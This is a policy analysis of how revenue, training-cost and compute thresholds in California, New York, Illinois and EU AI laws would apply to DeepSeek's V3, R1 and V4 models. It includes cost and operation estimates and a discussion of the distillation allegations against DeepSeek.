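DeepSeek's revenue is a poor measure of how widely people use its models, which gives legislators less reason to accept a delay. DeepSeek's licence lets others run the models and charge for access. When an American cloud company sells access to R1 from its own servers, customers pay that company, and DeepSeek need not receive anything. People who run the model on their own computers pay no one for it. The millions of people who used DeepSeek's free app in early 2025 also added nothing to its sales.

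Where DeepSeek does charge, its prices are low. The Decoder reported that V4-Pro cost roughly one-eleventh as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input and one thirty-fifth as much for output. At those prices, DeepSeek would earn $500 million for processing the same amount of text that would earn OpenAI $5.5 billion to $17.5 billion, depending on the mix of input and output. A revenue threshold can therefore exempt one developer and not another with identical usage, because the first charges less.

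A price change can also move a developer across the revenue threshold without changing the risk. The Information attributed part of DeepSeek's growth in 2026 to higher prices. If the higher prices take DeepSeek past $500 million, the company will take on new duties for 2027 even if its models have no more users than before. A developer that wanted to stay exempt could cut its prices.

Spending data are still somewhat useful. The Decoder reported that Ramp, a financial services firm that tracks purchases by more than 50,000 companies, found DeepSeek was among the fastest-growing software suppliers to American businesses in June 2026. But those figures would not count businesses that ran DeepSeek's free weights on their own machines as customers.

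### The investors' case for revenue thresholds

The fullest argument for a revenue test comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has a financial interest in lighter rules for start-ups. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that expensive training does not show that a developer is large, because start-ups also have to spend heavily to compete. A company can't earn much revenue until it has released a product and won customers, and by then it should be able to pay for lawyers and auditors.

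They add that revenue is easier to measure than training cost, which developers may have to divide among several companies when one builds on another's model. They also generally prefer to regulate the use of AI rather than its development, so that researchers can experiment freely until a product reaches the market.

Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold because it would cover many start-ups, and suggest looking at much higher figures, such as the $100 billion in revenue in a Texas proposal. In 2025, a threshold that high would have covered only the largest technology groups and exempted every company whose main business was building frontier models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It might suit a competition law, but it would leave several frontier developers outside a law on catastrophic risk.

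DeepSeek also weakens the claim that revenue shows who can afford to comply, because money raised from investors doesn't count as revenue. In its first outside funding round in mid-2026, the company raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to The Decoder. In April, investors had been discussing a valuation of $10 billion. Liang supplied about $3 billion, which is six times California's revenue threshold. By July, DeepSeek was in early talks about another round at a valuation of about $71 billion.

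Appenzeller and Perault partly concede this, noting that even a company with substantial revenue may have little to spare for compliance because training costs so much. If developers with high revenue can be short of money and those with low revenue can have plenty, revenue alone is a rough guide to what a developer can afford. A test that also counted funds raised would reflect DeepSeek's resources in 2026, but not in January 2025, when High-Flyer was paying for its research.

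Their preference for regulating use reflects a more basic disagreement. Regulating use works best when the developer controls access to the product, because the law can then apply at the moment of sale. The developer of an open-weight model releases it before any sale and may never sell it. If the weights can help someone carry out a cyberattack, that danger exists from the day of release, so a duty to test the model is most useful before then.

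Revenue has the practical advantage that companies already have to record it. However, outsiders can check it only if the accounts are public, and DeepSeek's are not. The evidence for its sales is largely a theoretical figure from the company and a report based on two unnamed people. DeepSeek's planned stock-market listing should make its revenue easier to check, since listed companies have to publish audited accounts.

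## Exemptions by training cost

A training-cost test can apply before a model exists, while a revenue test applies to a new developer only after it has sold something. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both used a cost test with a main threshold of $100 million. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, far below that threshold. But the figure covers only part of what DeepSeek spent, and the result of a cost test can depend on which spending the law counts.

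### How DeepSeek calculated $5.576 million

The cost calculation starts from GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU, the type of chip developers use to train models, running for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the work into three stages and assumes that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

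| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.576 million is a hypothetical rental cost, since DeepSeek described the cluster as its own. The company also said that the amount covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Newspapers that presented the figure as the cost of building a frontier AI company ignored this caveat.

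The reported 2.8 million GPU-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training costs to V3's size and data, and arrives at about 2.5 million. Its dollar figure is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. The estimate relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text, which outsiders can't check the way they can check an open-weight model's parameter count.

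Other developers have reported similar hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and about 6 million H200 hours for Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on roughly as much text as V3. Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, which helps explain the difference. At $2 an hour, gpt-oss would have cost $4.2 million, less than V3. OpenAI is a far larger company than DeepSeek, so a cheap final run is weak evidence that the developer is small.

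### R1 and V4

DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the paper. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek started from V3 Base, the version of V3 before post-training, and taught it to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The published cost therefore covers only this additional work.

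According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating training data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a cost of $530,000 for the same kind of training on its M1 model, so DeepSeek's figure is not an outlier.

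R1 cost about $5.9 million to train, including the cost of training V3 Base. Press reports that put the cost at $294,000 left out about 95% of the computing used.

DeepSeek has not disclosed a training cost for V4, but it has published enough to allow a rough estimate. The computing needed for pre-training grows roughly with the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek's V4 report gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, against V3's 37 billion and 14.8 trillion:

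(49 × 33) ÷ (37 × 14.8) ≈ 2.95

If DeepSeek used its chips as efficiently as before, V4-Pro's pre-training took about 7.9 million H800 hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. The same method gives about $4 million for V4-Flash. Both estimates exclude post-training, which was probably a larger expense than for V3. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then merged their skills into one model. Even if V4-Pro actually cost five times the estimate, the total would still be below $100 million.

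### Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending

DeepSeek spent far more in total than its final runs cost, judging by Tom's Hardware's figure of more than $500 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800 and H100. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the additional cost of operating them at more than $900 million.

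These estimates depend on the number and type of chips, which remain in dispute. High-Flyer is known to have bought about 10,000 older A100s before the US restricted exports, and DeepSeek has disclosed the 2,048 H800s used for V3. Estimates of any other chips are inferred from the chip trade. American officials and executives have suggested that DeepSeek obtained restricted H100s, while Nvidia said in 2025 that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. The SemiAnalysis total also includes chips that High-Flyer may have used for trading.

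A training run can cost little even when the hardware it uses is expensive. *Beyond Release* (2025) puts the price of eight H200s, a later chip than the H800, at $256,000 excluding servers, or $32,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips in V3's training cluster would cost about $66 million. If the chips last four years, the 57-day run used about 4% of their life, worth $2.5 million. Servers, networking, electricity and the owner's margin could account for the rest of a $5.6 million rental bill.

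The cost of experiments is harder to estimate because DeepSeek has published nothing about it. At $2 per GPU-hour, the $100 million threshold equals 50 million GPU-hours, or 2.8 years of continuous use of V3's 2,048-chip cluster. If DeepSeek did all its research for V3 on that cluster, the total cost, including experiments, would probably have stayed below the threshold. With 10,000 chips, it could have reached 50 million GPU-hours in seven months.

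| What the law counts | Amount | Above $5 million? | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's additional training only | $0.3 million | No | No |
| V3's final training run | $5.6 million | Yes | No |
| V3 Base and R1 together | About $5.9 million | Yes | No |
| V3 with all failed runs and experiments | Undisclosed | Yes | Only if the total was 18 times the final run |
| Chips for the V3 cluster | About $66 million, at H200 prices | Yes | No |
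| All of DeepSeek's hardware | More than $500 million, as reported | Yes | Yes |

### What a cost test should count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting all the technical costs of a project, including work that did not feed directly into the final model. If a developer trains five versions and releases the best one, the costs of the four rejected versions would count too, as would those of a "teacher" model whose outputs the developer used for training.

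Casper and his co-authors use V3 as their example of a misleadingly low reported cost. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning with outputs from a model in the R1 series, but left the cost of that model out of the $5.576 million. They conclude that the real cost was much greater. DeepSeek has since published R1's cost, which weakens this part of their argument. R1's additional training cost $294,000, and it started from V3 Base, which the V3 figure already includes. The model DeepSeek used may have been an earlier version with a different cost, but the omission looks small. If the real cost was much greater, unreported experiments are a more likely reason.

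The broad count still excludes staff, operations and hardware purchases, because Casper and colleagues define development as data work, training, testing and building the surrounding software. The cost of V3 would therefore exclude the $1.6 billion in servers but include the rental value of all server time spent on V3 experiments. Casper and colleagues would also let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, because counting it would give developers near the threshold a reason to test less.

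The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended a narrower measure in 2024, counting only the end-to-end training of the final model and excluding discarded branches. Researchers often use one experiment for several models, and this approach avoids having to divide the cost among them, which would be partly arbitrary. A developer can also forecast the cost of a planned training run more easily than the cost of all the research leading up to it.

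The better count depends on the threshold's purpose. The cost of the final run is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, since failed experiments don't directly make the released model stronger. But total spending is more informative if the threshold is meant to spare companies that can't afford to comply. By that measure, DeepSeek was not a poor company in January 2025, regardless of what V3's final run cost.

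### SB 1047's $100 million line

SB 1047 combined its $100 million threshold with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and priced training at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, training V3 cost about one-eighteenth of the dollar threshold. The cost would have reached $100 million only at about $36 per GPU-hour, so V3 would fall below the threshold even if the assumed price were several times too low.

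SB 1047 also set a lower threshold of $10 million for developers that fine-tuned a model already covered by the bill. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3 Base, which was not a covered model, and the extra training cost $294,000. R1 would have fallen below both thresholds.

Counting the cost of experiments might have changed the result if DeepSeek's were very expensive, but nothing it has published indicates that they were. The bill also would not have covered V4-Pro, at an estimated $16 million. The cost test would therefore have excluded DeepSeek's main models for at least sixteen months after V3, even as the company became much richer.

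### New York's clause on distilled models

The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same two conditions for its main definition of a frontier model. It counted only the cost of computing for the final training run, which developers had to calculate using average published US cloud prices at the start of training.

The bill added a second route for distilled models. In distillation, a developer uses the outputs of one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. As Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee, companies routinely distil their own models, and Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Distillation is a problem for a cost test because the student can acquire abilities that someone else paid to develop.

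Four conditions had to hold before a distilled model brought its developer under the bill:

1. The teacher met the main test, with more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million.
2. The developer used supervised learning to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities".
3. The student's own computing cost more than $5 million.
4. The developer had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

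The bill as introduced had no $5 million minimum, according to an earlier text from the New York State Senate. The legislature presumably added it to exempt researchers who distil small models cheaply. The minimum happens to be just below DeepSeek's reported cost for V3.

V3 would have met the third condition by a narrow margin. Its cost would have been under $5 million at any price below $1.79 per GPU-hour, and $3.2 million at the price of about $1.16 implied by *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*. But the bill would not have let developers choose their own price. American cloud companies do not normally offer the H800, so the H100 is the obvious substitute. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists H100 prices of $2.49 to $2.69 an hour at one cloud provider in April 2026, which would put V3 at $6.9 million to $7.5 million. The bill would have required average prices from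 2024, but these later prices suggest that V3 was probably above $5 million.

Whether R1 meets the bill's cost threshold depends on the meaning of "final training run". R1 meets it, at about $5.9 million, if the term includes training the base model, but falls far short if the term covers only the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek added. The bill did not say how to treat a model trained in stages, although developers build almost all modern models that way.

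The fourth condition would have exempted DeepSeek anyway. Only spending on frontier models counted toward the $100 million. Even if New York had accepted that V3, R1, V4-Pro and V4-Flash were all distilled from covered American models, their combined computing cost, including estimates for V4, would have been about $26 million at $2 an hour. At $2.69 an hour, and with V3 Base counted twice, the total would have been about $42 million. DeepSeek would have needed about eighteen models as expensive as V3 to become a "large developer", and only large developers had duties under the bill.

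The AI Alliance, an industry group that campaigned against the bill, told its supporters that spending more than $5 million on a distilled model was enough to bring a developer under the Act. This was wrong because it left out the $100 million condition. The clause mainly affected rich companies that distilled their own frontier models. Had OpenAI distilled gpt-oss from a covered model, the cost at the April 2026 prices would have been $5.2 million to $5.6 million, just enough to make gpt-oss a frontier model. The clause would not have covered a newcomer that distilled OpenAI's models.

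### The distillation allegations

The first two conditions depend on whether DeepSeek copied from American models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both alleged. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. OpenAI did not publish the data behind its claim.

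In February 2026 OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to a US House committee. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used disguised routes to get around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect model outputs automatically. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total.

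Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about its evidence. It cited patterns in IP addresses, payment methods and the details of requests, and said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Outsiders cannot check this without Anthropic's logs. Both companies compete with DeepSeek and favour tighter export controls on China, so they have an interest in showing that DeepSeek's success depended on their work. The detail makes the accusation credible but does not show how much the exchanges improved DeepSeek's models.

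DeepSeek answered part of the charge in supplementary material for the *Nature* paper, writing that V3 Base learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but it denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pre-training. This response predates the 2026 accusations and covers only the earlier models.

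The published account of R1 is consistent with the denial, at least for reasoning. Guo and colleagues gave R1-Zero no worked examples and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For R1, DeepSeek generated about 600,000 examples of reasoning with its own model and kept the correct ones. If this account is accurate, DeepSeek did not need o1's reasoning for most of the improvement, although V3 Base could have learned something from OpenAI's text beforehand.

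Proving that DeepSeek used American outputs would not have settled the matter under New York's clause:

- **Indirect copying.** Pre-training on a web page that contains ChatGPT's answers arguably uses "the output" of a larger model. Read that broadly, the clause could treat almost every recent model as distilled. Read narrowly, it would miss a developer that collected such pages on purpose.
- **The method.** Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. The clause covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given examples.
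- **The teacher's cost.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A student of that model would have been outside the clause, however much it had copied. OpenAI has not published the cost or computing power of o1.
- **The teacher's size.** V3's acknowledged teacher came from the R1 series, which DeepSeek built on V3 Base. A model of the same size is not a "larger" model, and this one was also too cheap to be a covered teacher.

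New York would therefore have needed confidential information from the teacher model's developer as well as from DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been glad to provide evidence of copying, but they would have had less reason to reveal what their own models had cost to train.

### The clause disappears

The New York State Senate's amending bill repealed and replaced the article containing the distillation clause. The new definitions, which follow California's, contain no test of training cost and no separate rule for distilled models.

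The amendment requires a developer to add the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that used for the original run, a question the cost test had left open. R1's total would therefore include the computing used to train V3 Base.

Losing the clause made no immediate difference to DeepSeek, since the $100 million condition on training spending had already excluded it. If DeepSeek's revenue does bring it into the top tier, it will face a weaker law than the version passed in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The replacement relies on disclosure and carries much lower fines.

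### Verifying costs and moving them elsewhere

Both SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act left developers to make a reasonable assessment of their own costs. A regulator could check the price per GPU-hour against published rates. It could also compare the reported hours with the model's size and the amount of training data, as outside researchers did for V3. Failed runs and experiments leave no trace in the released model, so a regulator would need the developer's internal records to check what they cost.

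A company that rents its chips leaves a second set of records with the cloud provider. SB 1047 used this by placing duties on computing providers and auditors, whereas RAISE and SB 53 bind only model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. Even SB 1047's approach would have been of limited use with DeepSeek, because the company trained V3 on its own cluster in China. *Nature*'s peer reviewers could ask for more detail about R1, but they did not audit DeepSeek's accounts.

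Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that an auditor could examine, with reasons for every estimate and exclusion. They compare it to the records companies already give financial regulators. Such a report would have shown whether V3's experiments cost $10 million or $200 million. It would also have required a small developer to do a good deal of accounting just to prove it was exempt.

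A developer can stay below a cost threshold by moving spending out of the count in several ways. If only the final stage counts, it can spend most of the money on a base model and report only the small cost of turning that into the finished product. R1's $294,000 shows how large the effect could be, although DeepSeek had no such law to avoid. If free public resources do not count, the developer can openly release its base model and then build on it. Casper and his co-authors would close this gap by counting anything the same developer had openly released within about the previous six months.

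Two connected companies could also avoid a training-cost threshold if one trained the base model and the other finished it, each spending less than the threshold. The first version of the RAISE Act had no affiliate rule like the one in the revenue test, but it defined a "person" to include a group acting in concert. New York could have used that definition to treat DeepSeek and High-Flyer as one developer if they had split the work.

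Buying outputs from a stronger model is probably the hardest case to capture in dollars. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek produced 5,000 tokens, they would have cost about $11,000 at the price that *Beyond Release* lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $15 per million output tokens. Counting the full amount would have added almost nothing to DeepSeek's total. New York's clause was meant to address this by using the teacher's cost, but it had no effect on newcomers because it also required the student's developer to have spent $100 million itself. A test based on a company's yearly research spending would avoid having to assign costs to individual models, but it too would miss most of the value of copied outputs.

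Falling GPU rental prices also weaken a fixed dollar limit. At $2 per GPU-hour, a developer can use 50 million hours before reaching $100 million, enough for about eighteen training runs like V3's. At $1, it can use twice as many, and better training methods let it get more from each hour. To cover the same kind of model each year, a legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold.

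## The computing-power threshold and how the tests combine

A dollar limit on training gets looser as chips get cheaper to rent. A limit on operations avoids this problem, because 10^26 operations is the same amount of arithmetic at any price. California, New York, Illinois and the EU use a limit of this kind, and the three states combined it with a test of cost or revenue. DeepSeek's technical reports give the size of each model and the amount of training text, which is enough to estimate how its models compare with these limits on operations.

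### V3 and R1

Researchers usually estimate training compute with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, it performs about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

For V3, this gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

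That is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of V3's size, DeepSeek would have needed about 450 trillion tokens.

The reported GPU-hours provide a second estimate. The number of operations equals the chip time in seconds multiplied by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for the H800 and assumes that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of the peak. On these figures, V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training amount to between 1.4 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

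The first estimate is at the top of that range because Epoch's figure assumes the chip is working with 16-bit numbers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process about twice as fast. Doubling the peak speed moves the range to between 2.8 and 6.6 × 10^24, which includes the first estimate.

Even if every chip had run at its full 8-bit speed for all 2.788 million reported hours, training V3 would have used 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the American threshold of 10^26. V3 could therefore have reached the threshold only if DeepSeek had left most of its chip time out of the report.

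*DeepSeek-R1* lists 147,000 GPU-hours of extra training for R1, which add little to the total. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model spends much of the time generating answers, and Epoch assumes it reaches only 5% to 20% of the chips' peak speed. At those rates, the extra training took at most about 10^23 operations, or 3% of V3's pre-training. Including V3 Base, R1's training took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations.

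An independent search by Epoch AI supports the view that these models were below the European threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 operations or more, and none came from DeepSeek. Epoch had specifically checked Chinese leaderboards, and its list includes models from ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI.

### V4-Pro and the European threshold

The same rule puts V4-Pro almost exactly on the European line:

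6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This is 3% below 10^25. Rounding in the published figures could raise the result to 9.95 × 10^24 at most, so rounding alone can't close the gap. But the rule covers only pre-training, and several other parts of the work add to the total.

The largest is probably post-training. DeepSeek's V4 report describes more than ten specialist models, each trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final model then generated text and learned from how the specialists would have continued it. DeepSeek has not specified how much computing this took, but the remaining gap is only 3 × 10^23 operations. Filling it would take three rounds of training on R1's scale at the top of Epoch's efficiency range, or twelve at the bottom.

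The more recent V3.2 used more than 10% as much computing for post-training as for pre-training, according to an independent technical summary of V4. Adding 10% for post-training would bring V4-Pro's total to about 1.07 × 10^25 operations.

Synthetic data is another source of error. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so V4-Pro could have closed the gap to the threshold by generating 3 trillion tokens of training text. A recital of the AI Act counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward the cumulative total.

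The rule also ignores the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on texts of up to a million tokens. To save memory, DeepSeek's software discards some intermediate results and recalculates them. If a regulator counted repeated operations, repeating a tenth of the forward calculations would be enough to bring the total above 10^25.

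| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| R1, including V3 Base | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.4 × 10^24 | 34% | 3% |
| V4-Flash, pre-training only | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2% |
| V4-Pro, pre-training only | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 10% |
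| V4-Pro, with V3.2's share of post-training | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 1.07 × 10^25 | 107% | 11% |

V4-Pro therefore probably exceeds the European threshold, but nobody outside DeepSeek can be sure. Epoch's list is too old to include it. DeepSeek's separate technical documentation for V4 gives the parameter counts but not the number of tokens or operations.

A difference of a few per cent in training computation has large legal consequences here. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, treats a language model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. All the models in the table far exceed that. Under EU rules, their developer must provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but an open-source licence exempts it from drawing up technical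 documentation, as CSIS notes.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities". The developer then loses the open-source concession and must evaluate the model and reduce serious risks. The developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

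### How the conditions combine

Under SB 1047 and the main definition in the first RAISE Act, a model had to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold to be covered. In a law of this form, a size exemption can matter only for developers whose models exceed the compute threshold, because other developers would have no duties even without the exemption.

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply the tests in sequence, so revenue matters only for a developer that is already above 10^26 operations. The European rules for systemic risk have no condition on company size.

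The table applies each measure to DeepSeek as if it had been in force on both dates.

| Measure | Main test | R1, January 2025 | V4-Pro, April 2026 | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million to train | Not covered | Not covered | Compute and cost, each sufficient alone |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26; full duties also need revenue over $500 million | Not covered | Not covered | Compute |
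| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million, or the distillation clause | Not covered | Not covered | Compute and cost, each sufficient alone, on the main route |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Compute |
| Illinois SB 315 | Full duties need over 10^26 and revenue over $500 million | Not covered | Not covered | Compute |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25, or designation | Not covered without designation | Probably covered | Compute |

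SB 53's compute threshold excluded DeepSeek regardless of its revenue. V3 used one-thirtieth of the threshold amount and V4-Pro about a tenth, so the uncertainties that matter in Europe don't affect the outcome in California. Even if High-Flyer's fees had taken DeepSeek past $500 million in revenue in 2025, it would have had no duties under SB 53 when it released V4.

The case is slightly different under SB 1047 because DeepSeek's models were also far below $100 million in estimated training cost. Either test alone would have excluded them, so removing the cost test would not have brought them under the bill.

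The distillation clause in the first RAISE Act is a possible exception because it set no compute minimum for the student model, though it did require a teacher above 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reported that no known model exceeded that figure at the end of 2024, so no known model would have qualified as R1's teacher. By April 2026, such models existed. If New York could have proved that DeepSeek distilled V4-Pro from one of them, the outcome would have depended on whether DeepSeek had spent $100 million.

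No model was known to exceed 10^26 operations when R1 came out, so SB 53, had it been in force, would have applied only to developers with such a model still in training or undisclosed. OpenAI's o1, the model R1 was meant to match, would probably have been outside the law too, although OpenAI's revenue was far above $500 million.

### When the size test would decide

A size exemption matters for developers that use more than 10^26 operations and still have little revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model above that threshold. xAI was less than two years old, but Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, whose revenue would have counted toward xAI's total under the affiliate rule. A start-up with similar funding and no high-revenue affiliate would have had only the lighter duties.

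Under the two laws based on cost, the cost test would have been redundant for a developer training as DeepSeek trained V3, because the compute threshold was harder to meet. At V3's efficiency, 10^26 operations take about 81 million H800 hours, which cost $162 million at $2 an hour. The developer would therefore reach $100 million at about 6 × 10^25 operations, well before the compute threshold.

If the rental price of a chip falls below about $1.23 an hour, a developer could pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the cost test would exempt it. Better chips have the same effect. SB 1047's cost condition, at first a formality, would over time have exempted efficient developers.

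### How well compute predicts capability

Since the size tests did not exclude DeepSeek, its case is better evidence against a high compute threshold than against exemptions for small firms. Bommasani and colleagues have doubts about both, and would use compute at most as a first filter. DeepSeek would have reached the second test only if that filter were set below 10^26, because neither R1 nor V4-Pro passed that level.

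Their March 2025 list of frontier models shows that the problem extended to large companies. It includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B alongside R1. Epoch AI put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24 operations, and QwQ-32B has less than half as many parameters. If Alibaba pre-trained both on about the same amount of text, QwQ-32B took roughly as much computing as V3. The American threshold would have missed it even though Alibaba is one of China's largest companies.

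In a comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Commission acknowledged that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, while many other models were probably above the threshold. The Commission wanted to adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with tests of what models can do.

The growing number of models above 10^25 is a reason to raise the threshold, so that the regulator can concentrate on the strongest, but DeepSeek's efficiency is a reason to lower it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens more models would soon exceed the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to a change. If the Commission raised the threshold to the American level, V4-Pro would fall below it.

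Compute is a useful measure for comparing models from the same developer and period, because more of it produces a stronger model, but the gain varies widely between tests. V4-Pro took almost four times as many pre-training operations as V4-Flash. DeepSeek reports that the V4-Pro base model scored 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, against 30.1% for V4-Flash. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, V4-Pro led by only 87.5% to 86.9%.

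Compute is much less reliable for comparing models from different dates. V4-Flash took about three-quarters as many pre-training operations as V3, yet its base model beat the base model of V3.2, which came after V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek also claims that V4-Flash performs about as well as GPT-5.2 on reasoning tasks when given plenty of time to reason. V4-Flash's training compute is a quarter of the European threshold and a fortieth of the American one.

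According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the next release's base model performs on a par with V4-Pro's while using far fewer active parameters. If DeepSeek trained it on the same 33 trillion tokens, with at most 16 billion active parameters, training took no more than 3.2 × 10^24 operations. The EU might then have presumed a systemic risk for DeepSeek's model in April but not for its similarly capable model in September.

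These results come from DeepSeek's own tests, and V4.1-Flash did not match V4-Pro on all of them. On LongBench-V2, which measures how well models handle long documents, it scored 45.2% against 51.5% for V4-Pro. The amount of training text is also an assumption, but the model would have needed more than 100 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations in pre-training, so it would probably have stayed below the European threshold even with a much larger data set.

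A compute threshold can also cover models of little concern. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 includes Inflection-2, from 2023, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. Few people would have rated either as highly as R1 in January 2025. European law allows developers above the threshold to argue that their models pose no systemic risk, but it doesn't require developers below it to show that their models are safe.

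Estimating compute from benchmark scores would not solve the problem. Epoch sometimes does this when developers publish too little information. It tested the method on V3's predecessor, V2, and got 4.6 × 10^24 operations, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. V2 had gained more capability from each operation than the models Epoch used for comparison.

### The defence of compute thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos accept that compute is an imprecise measure but consider it a simple way to select models for closer attention. Their case relies on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. A threshold based on this relation only has to identify models that deserve testing, not prove that they are dangerous.

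The history of frontier AI gives this some support. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, where the leading developers have the most computing power. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. DeepSeek itself placed V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

Compute may therefore be a better predictor of who reaches a new capability first than of who reaches it next. This would be enough for a law that needs early warning of new dangers, but it is less satisfactory for preventing harm, because a follower can release an open-weight model with the same capability a few months later.

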